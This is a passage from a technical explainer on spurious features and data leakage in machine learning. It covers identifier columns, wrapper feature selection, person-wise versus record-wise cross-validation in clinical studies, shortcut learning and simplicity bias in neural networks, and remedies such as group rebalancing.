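Automatically checking each column can fill part of the gap. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) tests how well each column alone predicts the label. In DS2OS, a dataset for detecting attacks, the time stamp scored 0.9999, compared with 0.972 for always guessing the majority label, because the attacks had been recorded in blocks of time. With all columns, XGBoost had an F1 score of 0.999 for attacks, where 1 is perfect. Removing the time stamp lowered the score to 0.90, and also removing the address and identifier columns lowered it to just over 0.8.

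A screen like this works for source markers, but it can miss a true unique identifier or mistake it for something else, depending on the measure. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (2026) uses three measures to audit categorical columns from a network security dataset. One is the share of rows whose value occurs under only one label, and the audit treats a share of 100% as a sign of a "relabelling of the target". A unique identifier also always has a share of 100%. Another measure, mutual information, is the same as information gain before normalisation, so it has the bias that Quinlan described.

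The audit's remaining measure is the held-out accuracy of a decision tree that uses only the column in question. A random identifier does no better than guessing the majority label, while a source marker does well. A column with a perfect share but held-out accuracy no better than guessing is therefore probably an identifier, and a column that scores high on both needs a closer look at how the data were collected. A screen based on held-out accuracy alone would miss a random identifier. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* avoids this by removing identifier columns regardless of their scores, but someone has to recognise them first.

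## Does testing on held-out data catch the identifier?

John and colleagues wanted to replace filters such as FOCUS with wrappers, which score each feature subset by its accuracy on held-out rows. A feature therefore gains nothing just by fitting the training labels. This test is enough to reject a record number that appears in only one row, but it can miss an identifier shared by all of a person's rows. If the analyst divides those rows at random, the same identifier appears in both the training and held-out data.

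### How a wrapper scores a record number

The wrapper of John and colleagues works like this:

1. Start with no features (forward selection) or with all of them (backward elimination).
2. List the subsets that differ from the current one by a single feature.
3. Score each subset by cross-validation, for which John and colleagues divided the training rows into 25 parts.
4. Move to the subset with the best score, and stop when no change helps.
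5. Train the learner on all the training rows with the chosen features, and measure its accuracy on a test set that played no role in the search.

Suppose the wrapper tests the record number on the table of eight patients, holding out one patient at a time. The learner predicts the most common label among the training patients who match the held-out patient on the chosen features. If nobody matches, it predicts the most common label overall.

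| Features | Correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Record number | 6 |
| A | 4 |
| B | 4 |
| C | 6 |
| A and B | 8 |
| First bit of the record number | 8 |

The held-out patient's number is never among the training numbers, so the learner always predicts its default, "healthy". The number therefore scores no better than an empty feature set, and Kohavi and John's penalty of 0.1% per feature makes its score slightly worse. A search through all subsets of the number and the three findings would choose A and B together.

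Forward selection would stop before getting that far, because no single feature scores better than the empty set. A alone scores worse, since whenever the wrapper holds out a patient with A, two of the other three patients with A have the opposite label.

The first bit of the number classifies all eight patients correctly and uses one feature fewer than the true rule, so the wrapper would select it over that rule. Held-out rows come from the same table as the training rows, so a chance match that holds across the whole table also holds for them. The same is true of a source marker.

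### Results on CorrAL and other tables

John and colleagues tried their wrapper with ID3 and C4.5 on nine datasets. It changed accuracy significantly on only two, both artificial, and only when the wrapper used backward elimination.

One was parity5+5, a parity rule on five features with five irrelevant ones added. ID3 had an error rate of 50%, the same as guessing, and the wrapper reduced it to 0%. Any four of the relevant features give no information about the label, so a forward search finds no improvement to guide it towards all five, but a backward search starts with all five. Once the irrelevant features are removed, there are only 32 possible combinations of values, and the 100 training examples cover nearly all of them.

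The other was CorrAL, the table in which a feature that agrees with the label 75% of the time misleads greedy trees. Across all combinations of feature values, each of the four features in the true rule agrees with the label only about 69% of the time. A tree that tests the 75% feature first divides the 32 training examples into groups too small to reveal the rule, and then also tests the irrelevant feature. Backward elimination cut C4.5's error rate from 18.8% to 0%.

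On the other datasets, the main benefit was smaller trees. For credit applications, forward selection reduced C4.5's tree from 44 nodes to 16 and slightly improved its accuracy.

The CorrAL result depended on how the search was done. When Kohavi and John used forward selection on CorrAL, it picked the 75% feature and stopped, because adding any one other feature didn't improve the score. ID3's accuracy fell to 75%, from 100% without selection, where a clean-up step in their version of ID3 had already repaired the full tree. A more thorough backward search left C4.5 at 81.25%, the same as without selection.

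Results on real tables were more encouraging. In *Feature Subset Selection Using the Wrapper Method*, Kohavi and Sommerfield (1995) tested a wrapper with a broader search on 18 of them. The wrapper significantly improved ID3 on eight tables, made it significantly worse on one, and reduced the average error rate by 15%.

One of these tables, the Wisconsin breast cancer data, probably contained an identifier. The public version has nine measurements and a sample code number, and Kohavi and John list ten features. ID3 by itself used an average of 9.1 of the ten. With the wrapper it used 5.3, and its accuracy hardly changed (94.6% before, 93.9% after). We can't tell from the averages whether the wrapper dropped the sample number.

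### A long search overfits the held-out rows

A cross-validation score is an estimate, and a search that keeps the highest of many estimates is likely to keep one that is too high by chance. On 100 rows with evenly divided labels, a useless rule gets 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The best of 1,000 unrelated useless rules would get about 66%. With 500 rows, it would get about 57%.

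Kohavi and Sommerfield demonstrated this on a table of random features and random labels. With 100 examples, the estimate for the best subset found was 26 points too high. With 500, it was much closer to the truth. A guided search can get a higher score than testing 1,000 unrelated rules because it keeps extending subsets that have already scored well by chance.

The problem was milder on real tables with more than 250 examples. In 70 searches, ten estimates were more than two standard deviations too high and one was more than two standard deviations too low. Chance alone would produce three or four such errors in total. One search, on DNA sequences, ran for 29 hours because the estimates kept rising without much improvement on the test set.

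Noise in the estimates can also make a wrapper reject the right subset. On Monk3, another of the robot tasks, Kohavi and John's search evaluated a subset that gave ID3 100% accuracy on the test set. By chance, its cross-validation score was lower than that of a subset with 97.2% test accuracy, so the wrapper chose the worse one. In the 1994 experiments, one lucky score often stopped the search early because no later subset beat it.

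Researchers can't fully prevent a bad choice, but they can avoid reporting an inflated accuracy for it. Kohavi and John did this by putting the entire search inside an outer cross-validation. They set aside a tenth of the rows, ran the search on the rest with its own inner folds, tested the result on the rows set aside, and repeated this for each tenth. They call reporting the inner score instead "a subtle means of training on the test set".

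An analyst can easily make this mistake without running a wrapper. Suppose an analyst has data on 50 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 columns of coin tosses. The analyst finds the column that best matches the labels, or their reverse, and then cross-validates a rule that uses it. The best column typically matches about 39 of the 50 patients, so cross-validation gives an accuracy of about 78%, although the rule will be right for only half of new patients. If the analyst chooses the column afresh inside each fold, the estimate drops to about 50%.

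### When one person supplies many records

An outer loop does not help if the held-out rows come from patients who also appear in the training data. Suppose each of the eight patients visits the clinic ten times, always with the same record number, findings and diagnosis, so the table has 80 rows. A record-wise split assigns each row to a fold at random, so almost every held-out visit has other visits by the same patient in the training data. Looking up the record number in those visits then gives the right diagnosis.

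A with B is also right every time, but it uses two features and the number is only one. On these folds, Kohavi and John's wrapper would choose the number, as FOCUS does. When a person-wise split holds out all ten visits of a patient together, the number scores 75% again and A with B still scores 100%.

Deleting the number does not fully solve the problem, because other columns can identify people too. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four people, each of whom always walks at their own fixed speed. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second. The other two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. With ten records per person and a record-wise split, speed predicts the disease perfectly, because each speed belongs to one person. The paper puts the accuracy of a person-wise split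 at roughly 50%. A learner that copies the label of the nearest speed would get all four people wrong.

They then compared the two splits on real data from 30 people who carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking and climbing up or down stairs. A random forest predicted the activity from 561 features of the phone's motion over about two and a half seconds. The person-wise error rate was 27% with data from only two people and 9% with 30, and it fell to about 7% when each test left out one of the 30. The record-wise error rate was about 2% regardless of the number of people. Everyone performed all six activities, so recognising a person was not enough to predict the activity, but the forest could still learn how each person walks or sits.

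In a simulation, Saeb and colleagues varied how much people differed from one another for reasons unrelated to illness. They measured the true error rate on ten simulated people left out of the cross-validation. With few people, larger differences between them greatly increased the person-wise error rate but not the record-wise one. The person-wise estimate was closer to the true error. The gap between the two error rates narrowed as the number of people grew, because 32 people are harder to tell apart than four.

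They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and 28 of them had used a record-wise split. Among the 47 papers that reported enough to compare, the median error rate was 5.6% for record-wise splits and 13% for person-wise splits. These papers studied different diseases with different data, so the difference is weaker evidence than the smartphone experiment. Both kinds of paper received about the same number of citations.

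### The objection to person-wise splits

Two reviewers of the paper, Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, published their views alongside a response by Saeb's team in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017).

Little disputes the claim that a record-wise split makes the training and test data dependent, because records can cluster by person and still be independent draws from one overall mixture of people. A random split then gives two samples from the same distribution, as cross-validation theory requires, whereas a person-wise split does not, because the held-out person's records differ from everyone else's. In a set of Parkinson's voice recordings, Little found this mismatch for every person on the feature examined, and almost no correlation between successive recordings of the same person. A model trained without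 one person's records may also miss part of the pattern it needs to learn, so some of the extra error in a person-wise test could come from underfitting.

The argument is sound if the next record comes from the same people. A new patient, however, adds a new cluster to the mixture, so the mismatch that Little describes will occur when the model is used. As in the disagreement over whether a social security number is irrelevant, the answer depends on which patients the probabilities refer to. Saeb's team reply that in a small group, a record-wise split would let a model diagnose Parkinson's disease from nose length.

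Little's other objections are stronger. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can use signs of age to tell the groups apart, and a person-wise split won't reveal this. Readers might trust the result more because the researchers used the recommended split. Little would run both splits, treat a gap between them as a warning, and look for the cause.

Varoquaux agrees that changing the split can measure a confound but doesn't remove it from the model. Wrappers are an exception because they select the model's features using scores from inner folds. When those folds are split by person, the wrapper in the clinic example drops the record number.

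Varoquaux also recommends holding out 10% to 20% of the data rather than one case at a time, because such small test sets give unreliable error estimates. Saeb's team add that even person-wise estimates can be too optimistic if developers keep adjusting a model after seeing its test results.

### A test for identity confounding

Chaibub Neto and colleagues call it identity confounding when a model predicts a diagnosis by recognising the person. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019), they measure it as follows:

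1. Split the records at random, so that most people have records on both sides.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, giving all of a person's records the same new label.
3. Train a model on the shuffled labels and test it on the held-out records.
4. Repeat the shuffling and training many times.

The shuffled labels have no connection with the disease, so a model can beat guessing only by recognising people. The test relies on an identifier's ability to fit any labelling, which is also why the record number's fit was worthless as evidence.

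They applied it to voice recordings that people with and without Parkinson's disease had made on their phones. They measured the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random record from a patient a higher score than a random record from a healthy person. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With 22 people, the AUCs from 1,000 shuffles of the labels were centred on 0.95, and the AUC for the real diagnoses fell in the middle of them. The model was recognising voices and had learned little or nothing about the disease. In a task where people tapped on the screen, the AUC for the real diagnoses was higher than almost all the AUCs for shuffled labels, so that model had also picked up some sign of the disease.

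Identity confounding weakened in larger groups, the largest of which had 240 people for voice and 290 for tapping. The number of people may explain this, but so may the number of recordings from each person. Everyone in the groups of 22 had supplied at least 100 recordings, while the minimum for the largest groups was only ten, which gave the model fewer chances to learn each voice.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues found some evidence for Little's point that models underfit in person-wise tests, and suggested recruiting more people. But underfitting cannot explain an AUC of 0.95 on shuffled labels. The shuffled-label test requires each person to have a single label, so it does not directly apply to tasks such as activity recognition, where one person's records have several labels.

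A more direct check is to train the model to identify which person each record came from. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* did this with records of children's movements, and the classifiers identified every child correctly. Shuffling the diagnoses child by child then confirmed that identity was a confounder.

### Comparisons from 2024 to 2026

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers usually cut each recording into segments of a few seconds, so one person can supply dozens or hundreds of rows. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) tested two published neural networks, changing only how the data were split into training and test sets. One task was to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's disease from 49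 with memory complaints but no diagnosed impairment, and the other was to detect seizures in 14 people with epilepsy. In *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, Geethapriya and Pattabiraman (2026) made the same comparison for several learners on 121 children, about half of whom had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

| Task | Learner | Record-wise accuracy | Person-wise accuracy |
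|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Neural network | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Seizures | Neural network | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| ADHD | Support vector machine | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| ADHD | Random forest | 86.3% | 65.1% |
| ADHD | Convolutional neural network | 75.2% | 72.7% |

The Alzheimer's network was no better than guessing on new people. The gap was smaller for seizures, which Brookshire and colleagues attribute to each patient having segments both with and without seizures. The network therefore can't simply attach one label to a person, although it can learn what a particular patient's seizures look like. They also surveyed 63 published studies that used neural networks on EEG, and only 17 clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split.

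The ADHD results suggest that the choice of features also matters. The random forest and the support vector machine, a classifier that fits a wide margin between the classes, both used signal strength in five frequency bands. The convolutional network, which learns its own filters, used the raw signal and lost only 2.5 points. But it was not clearly the better diagnostic tool, because its person-wise AUC was 0.72, the same as the support vector machine's, and it wrongly flagged almost half of the segments from children without ADHD.

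Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, measured how much frequency-band features depend on the person. In two datasets with repeated recordings, differences between people accounted for 70% and 81% of the variance, while differences between one person's sessions or runs accounted for less than 3%. They then trained a classifier solely to recognise 63 people, 33 of whom had depression. When they predicted depression by looking up the diagnosis of the person it named, the AUC was 1.000.

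A model trained on the depression diagnoses themselves had an AUC of 0.9996 with a record-wise split and 0.939 with a person-wise split. The high person-wise AUC suggests that the recordings also contain a real sign of depression, or of something else that differs between the groups. The record-wise AUC varied about a hundredth as much between repetitions as the person-wise AUC, so it looked more reliable as well as more accurate.

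Voice data give similar results. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) controlled for the amount of data when comparing the two splits, which reduces the concern that person-wise models do worse because they have less training data. Accuracy in detecting depression was still much lower on new speakers. Accuracy was 62% to 67% with features that carried little information about who was speaking.

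*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that a model predicting the severity of Parkinson's symptoms from voice had an R² of 0.105 with a record-wise split and −0.037 with a person-wise split. A negative R² means the model did worse than always predicting the average. Its typical error for a new patient was 9.12 points on the symptom scale, compared with 8.91 for always predicting the training patients' average score.

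The choice of split does not always matter. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) tested a model on photographs of about 10,000 celebrities, and its accuracy was 0.862 with either split. On recordings of short spoken commands, accuracy was 0.925 with a random split and 0.931 on new speakers. Both datasets contain far more people than the medical studies do, and a speaker's identity does not reveal which word they will say.

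### Matching the split to the use

Saeb's team and Varoquaux agree that the test should resemble the way people will use the model. In practice, this means holding out whatever will be new when the model is in use:

| Intended use | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing new patients | All records of some people |
| Diagnosing patients at a new hospital | All records from some hospitals |
| Following a known patient over time | Each person's later records |
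| Labelling the remaining records of the same people from the same period | Random records |

A person may therefore appear in both the training and test data when the model is meant to follow known people. *Take it Personally* (2026), on detecting emotions from a wearable pulse sensor, splits each participant's data by whole days, training on the earlier days and testing on the later ones. It compares a model trained without the participant's data, one trained on the participant's early data and everyone else's, and one trained on the participant alone. A random split would be unsuitable because readings taken a minute apart could be divided between training and test data, and the model could learn from records made after the moment it has to predict.

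A random record-wise split is legitimate for the last row of the table. For example, a hospital might have experts label a random half of its archived EEG segments and use a model to label the rest. A record-wise split is also harmless when each person supplies only one record, because splitting by record is then the same as splitting by person.

*A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (2026) defends sharing participants between training and test data for another purpose. In its main tests of a ring that estimates blood pressure, every participant had data in both sets, which it justifies by saying the aim was to compare models within a defined group. It tested generalisation separately on new datasets. The ADHD results show the risk in comparing models this way. The support vector machine scored 15 points higher than the convolutional network with the record-wise split, but seven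 points lower with the person-wise split. Sharing participants can favour the model that is best at recognising people, so the comparison is safe only if the model will be used on those same people.

If researchers select features or tune the model, they have to split both the inner and the outer folds by person. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) describes such nested designs for neural networks. Ten outer and ten inner folds require 100 training runs. Holding out one person at a time in both loops requires 870 runs for 30 people.

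Splitting the data by person still leaves source markers in place when everyone comes from the same few hospitals. Varoquaux describes a study of brain scans that held out entire sites for this reason. In another study, researchers predicting age from brain scans were concerned that older people move more in the scanner, so they tested their model on a subset of scans in which age and movement were uncorrelated. They could do this because some older people had kept still and some younger ones had moved. In Little's example, every healthy person is younger than every patient, so no such subset exists, and the researchers would have to recruit older healthy people.

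## Controlled experiments on shortcuts in neural networks

FOCUS chooses columns before the learner runs, whereas a neural network usually receives every input. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the error on the training examples, without counting how many inputs the network uses. But many settings of the weights usually fit those examples, and training may end at one that depends on a cue that fails on new cases, so a network can also make this mistake. To find out which cue a network uses, researchers add a predictive but unwanted cue to the training data, then scramble or reverse it in the test data.

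### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies decision rules by the tests they pass. A rule based on overfitting features works on the training examples but not on held-out examples from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails when conditions change. The intended rule works on both and still works when conditions change. By these definitions, a record number in a table with one row per patient is an overfitting feature, while a source marker is a shortcut.

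Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate a shortcut with images of stars and moons. In the training images, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. Shape separates the two classes, but so do location and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A three-layer fully connected network learned location. On images where stars and moons could appear anywhere, it did no better than guessing. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut.

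The simplicity of the location rule depends on how the input is encoded. In coordinates, the rule is an XOR of left or right with top or bottom. A network that reads pixels needs only a weighted sum, with positive weights in two corners and negative weights in the other two.

More recent work is more formal, but according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, but not in use, the spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part gives. The stars and moons example falls outside this definition because shape already determines the label, so location adds no information.

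### One simple cue among many complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which every feature predicts the label perfectly but some are more complex than others. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. In one dataset, each example has 50 coordinates. On the first, positive examples lie above zero and negative ones below, so one cut-off separates them. On each of the other 49, the labels alternate across five separate intervals, called slabs, so a rule needs four cut-offs.

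To see which coordinates a trained network used, the researchers shuffled the values of some coordinates among the test examples, as permutation importance does. Shuffling the first coordinate, the simple one, reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling the other 49 together changed none of their predictions. The result was the same with 249 complex coordinates and one simple one. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples once the simple coordinate was removed.

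FOCUS would not favour the simple coordinate, because the values hardly ever repeat, as with weight in grams, and it would stop at whichever column came first. Shah and colleagues rotated the data before training the networks, which mixed all 50 coordinates into every input. A network therefore had to combine the inputs to recover the simple coordinate and could not just pick a column.

Another version of the test used images, each with a handwritten digit above a photograph. Images in one class always had a zero and a car, and those in the other had a one and a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy, and replacing the photograph with one from the other class did not affect their results. Trained on the photographs alone, one of these networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

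Networks can rely on a simple cue even when other cues are more accurate. In another dataset, the simple coordinate was right only 95% of the time, while each of the others, with seven slabs, was always right. Six networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and about 50% when the simple coordinate was shuffled. They scored 98% or more on the training data, which is better than the simple coordinate allows, so they must have fitted many of the remaining examples in a way that did not generalise to the test data. A search for the smallest consistent set of features would have done better, provided someone had first rounded the values sensibly, because it would have rejected the simple coordinate for its errors and kept one with seven slabs.

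Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply one for networks with a single hidden layer and establish the bias there. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) covers a case close to Correlated XOR, in which the true rule is an XOR and a simpler spurious feature also predicts the label. When the network is trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard step-by-step method, the spurious feature competes with the XOR and eventually suppresses it. The spurious feature always dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. FOCUS would also select the spurious feature if it matched every training label, because it uses one column and the XOR uses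 two.

### Reliable cues and easy ones

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The paper's synthetic data have a core cue that is right 90% of the time and a shortcut cue that is right no more often than that. Each cue moves the example along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input space. Stretching the data along a cue's direction makes that cue more available.

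The experiments compared networks trained on 3,200 examples with the best possible classifier, which also makes some use of the shortcut cue. When both cues were equally predictive, the networks relied too much on the stretched one. With enough stretching, they relied on the shortcut cue even when it was less predictive than the other cue. The bias grew with the number of layers and was much smaller in networks with only linear units.

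Their theory gives a rough exchange rate between the two properties. Let a be a cue's availability, and let μ be the distance of each class average from the boundary, in standard deviations. In a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, predictions are more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂.

A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04, so the network favours the weaker cue once it is about 24% more available. A cue that is right only 60% of the time would have to be about five times as available as the 90% cue. These figures are approximate, because the derivation simplifies the network's equations and assumes very little spread within each class. A purely linear network has no such bias under the same analysis.

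Enlarging an object in an image has a similar effect to stretching a feature. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. A standard image network relied too heavily on the circle when it was larger, even when its colour was the less predictive of the two. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than it would for an ideal classifier. Accuracy on these images rose when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or removed the background's colour.

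Simplicity bias can also favour the core cue. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a training method that leads networks to learn different features at a more even pace. The experiments used images of handwritten digits with a spurious pixel added. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, networks trained with SGD relied mainly on it, and Muon did better.

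It is also uncertain whether the bias is towards simplicity itself. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur disproportionately often in the training data, and that these patterns merely tend to be simple.

### Memorising the exceptions

Most real datasets contain some examples that break the spurious pattern, such as a water bird photographed on land. One such example is enough for FOCUS to reject the background as sufficient on its own, but a large network can keep using the background and fit the exception separately.

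Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied this on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, which is much rarer among the men there. They divided each dataset into groups by label and spurious attribute and measured the error in the worst group. During training, they gave the rare groups extra weight so that each group counted equally. They also made a synthetic dataset of 3,000 examples in which a spurious attribute agreed with the label 90% of the time.

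| Dataset | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% |

The small models made some training errors, while the large ones made none. The large models also had lower average test error, so anyone who looked only at the average would have chosen them. The CelebA models were full networks, but for Waterbirds only the last stage was trained, on features from a fixed image network.

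Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models end up with whichever solution requires memorising the fewest examples. In their synthetic data, the core features are so noisy that the best rule based on them gets about 16% of examples wrong, or roughly 480 of the 3,000. The spurious features reveal the spurious attribute almost without error, so a rule based on them is wrong only on the 300 exceptions and leaves fewer examples to memorise. If half the examples were exceptions, that rule would get 1,500 wrong, and using the core features would leave fewer to memorise. Consistent with this, large models did better than small ones on the worst group in the experiments when the groups were balanced.

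They prove a version of this for linear classifiers with many extra columns of random noise. Under their conditions, which include at most one exception in about 2,000 examples, a model with the noise columns has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a model without them can stay below one quarter.

With enough noise columns, the noise can serve as an identifier, because each example's noise points in nearly its own direction and the model can correct its answer for one example without affecting any other. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) compared training with and without such noise. Their data have a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that matches it 90% of the time but is five times as large. Without noise columns, the model first used the spurious feature, but the exceptions then pushed it towards the core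 feature, and it ended up classifying all kinds of test example correctly. With noise columns, the model used the noise to memorise the exceptions. The training error reached zero, so nothing pushed the model towards the core feature, and it failed on new exceptions.

Bayat and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations cause poor generalisation when combined with memorisation, but not always by themselves. This holds for data that contain exceptions to the spurious correlation. The networks trained on Shah and colleagues' first dataset had no exceptions to memorise and still ignored every complex feature.

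Trained image models also show evidence of memorisation. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a Waterbirds model's prediction for each training image depended on having trained on that image. The dependence was greater for birds on the wrong background. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorised exceptions to a small share of a network's neurons, which strongly affect training accuracy on the exceptions but hardly affect it on other examples.

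### Networks that receive real identifiers

Online shops and advertisers train networks directly on identifiers. These networks predict whether a user will click on an item, and their inputs include item numbers. Each number has its own embedding, a short list of weights where the network can store an answer for that item.

In *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) studied networks that predict clicks, using advertising data from Alibaba. Test performance rose during the first pass through the training data and dropped abruptly at the start of the second. They found the same drop on public data from Amazon and Taobao. Image networks, by contrast, usually train for hundreds of passes and overfit gradually.

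Changing the network's size made no clear difference. Neither did weight decay (which shrinks the weights) or dropout (which switches off random units), two standard protections against overfitting. The drop remained even when each identifier had an embedding of one number. Logistic regression, a linear model, overfitted slightly but showed no sudden drop.

Rare identifiers contributed to the drop. The less frequent half of all identifiers made up only 2.5% of occurrences. When Zhang and colleagues merged identifiers or replaced the rare ones with a default value, the drop became smaller, but the model became less accurate. An item number, unlike a random record number, is useful because the same item appears again in new data. Zhang and colleagues argue that the drop occurs because training makes the embeddings of familiar examples differ from those of new ones, and the later layers quickly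 adapt to the familiar ones in the second pass.

The usual response is to stop training after one pass over the data. *Mitigating Early Training Collapse in CTR Models* (2026) still describes networks with high-cardinality inputs whose performance peaks after a single pass and then gets worse.

### Fifty pixels that mean nothing to people

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, came closer to a search for the fewest features. They took networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and applied backward elimination to each image, repeatedly masking the pixel that mattered least to the network's confidence in its answer until only 5% of the pixels (about 51 of 1,024) were left. The table gives the accuracy of one type of network, ResNet18.

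| Test images | Trained on full images | Trained on images masked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95.2% | – |
| Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% | 51.3% |

Four people who saw the selected pixels named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for one trained on complete images. The pixels that sufficed were often outside the object, such as the plate and table around a pizza or the bamboo near a giant panda.

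Carter and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they take the retrained networks as proof that the pixel subsets contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. The original network selected the pixels for each test image according to its own answer, so the positions of the remaining pixels may reveal that answer to a second network. The 51.3% result for random pixels avoids this problem and is enough to show that a network can extract far more from scattered pixels than people can.

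The subsets also depended on the network. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but another copy, trained on the same data from a different random start, classified them with 25.8% accuracy. Many different small subsets are therefore sufficient, and training does not lead every network to the same ones. A network that can classify an image from a small subset of pixels may still use the other pixels when it is given the whole image.

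### How far the comparison with FOCUS goes

When several rules fit the training data, both neural networks and FOCUS select one using a preference unrelated to causation. In the experiments with planted cues, the networks often learned the wrong rule.

However, FOCUS minimises the number of columns, which none of the networks in these experiments did. Carter and colleagues had to search for their small subsets of pixels after training, and the subsets differed from image to image. A background of thousands of pixels is a more available cue than a small bird, even though it takes up more inputs.

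FOCUS and neural networks also treat identifiers differently. Suppose 1,000 patients, half of them ill, have random record numbers, and a network receives the number as a single numerical input. If the patients are sorted by record number, the label changes about 500 times, so a rule that fits the labels needs about 500 cut-offs. By Shah and colleagues' measure, the record number is therefore an extremely complex feature. A column that shows which hospital registered the patient needs only one cut-off. FOCUS counts each column as one feature, but a network will learn the hospital column far more easily. The network can easily memorise each patient's label only if the record number enters in another form, such as an embedding for each patient.

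*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses description length to predict which cue a network will learn. The number of bits needed to describe a rule is fixed, but the number needed to correct its errors grows with the number of training examples, so the rule that needs the fewest bits in total changes as data are added.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the label is whether the digit is below or above 5. The digit's shape is the intended cue. Its colour is a simple spurious cue. Each image also has a watermark from a bank of random patterns, with a separate bank for each source of images, so a network can learn the source only by memorising the patterns. Some made-up costs show how the choice changes:

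| Rule | Bits to describe the rule | Correct labels | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 90% | below about 4,900 |
| Shape | 1,000 | 95% | about 4,900 to 17,500 |
| Watermarks | 6,000 | 100% | above about 17,500 |

With more data, networks first stop using the simple shortcut, and a complicated one can later become worth learning. In the experiments, networks switched cues in the order the theory predicted.

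A watermark unique to each image, like the social security number, would never become worth using. Because these watermarks repeat across images, they are useful as source markers with many values, and a network with enough data will use them.

### Training remedies

The most direct remedy is to remove the imbalance between groups. Sagawa and colleagues discarded examples at random until every group was the same size as the smallest. On CelebA, this left only 3.4% of the training data, yet a large network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on everything. Average error was about 11% for both. Giving the rare groups more weight did not work for large models, because a model that can memorise every example can fit them under any weighting. Discarding examples instead leaves the spurious rule with as many exceptions as successes.

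This requires someone to label the spurious attribute in the training data. So does GroupDRO, which minimises the training loss of the worst group. Other methods try to find the exceptions automatically. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model, gives more weight to the examples that model gets wrong, and trains again. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) gives more weight to poorly predicted examples while retraining the last layer. Bayat and colleagues propose memorisation-aware training (MAT), which trains two networks on different halves of the data, uses each to predict the half it has not seen, and puts more emphasis on the examples they get wrong when training the final model.

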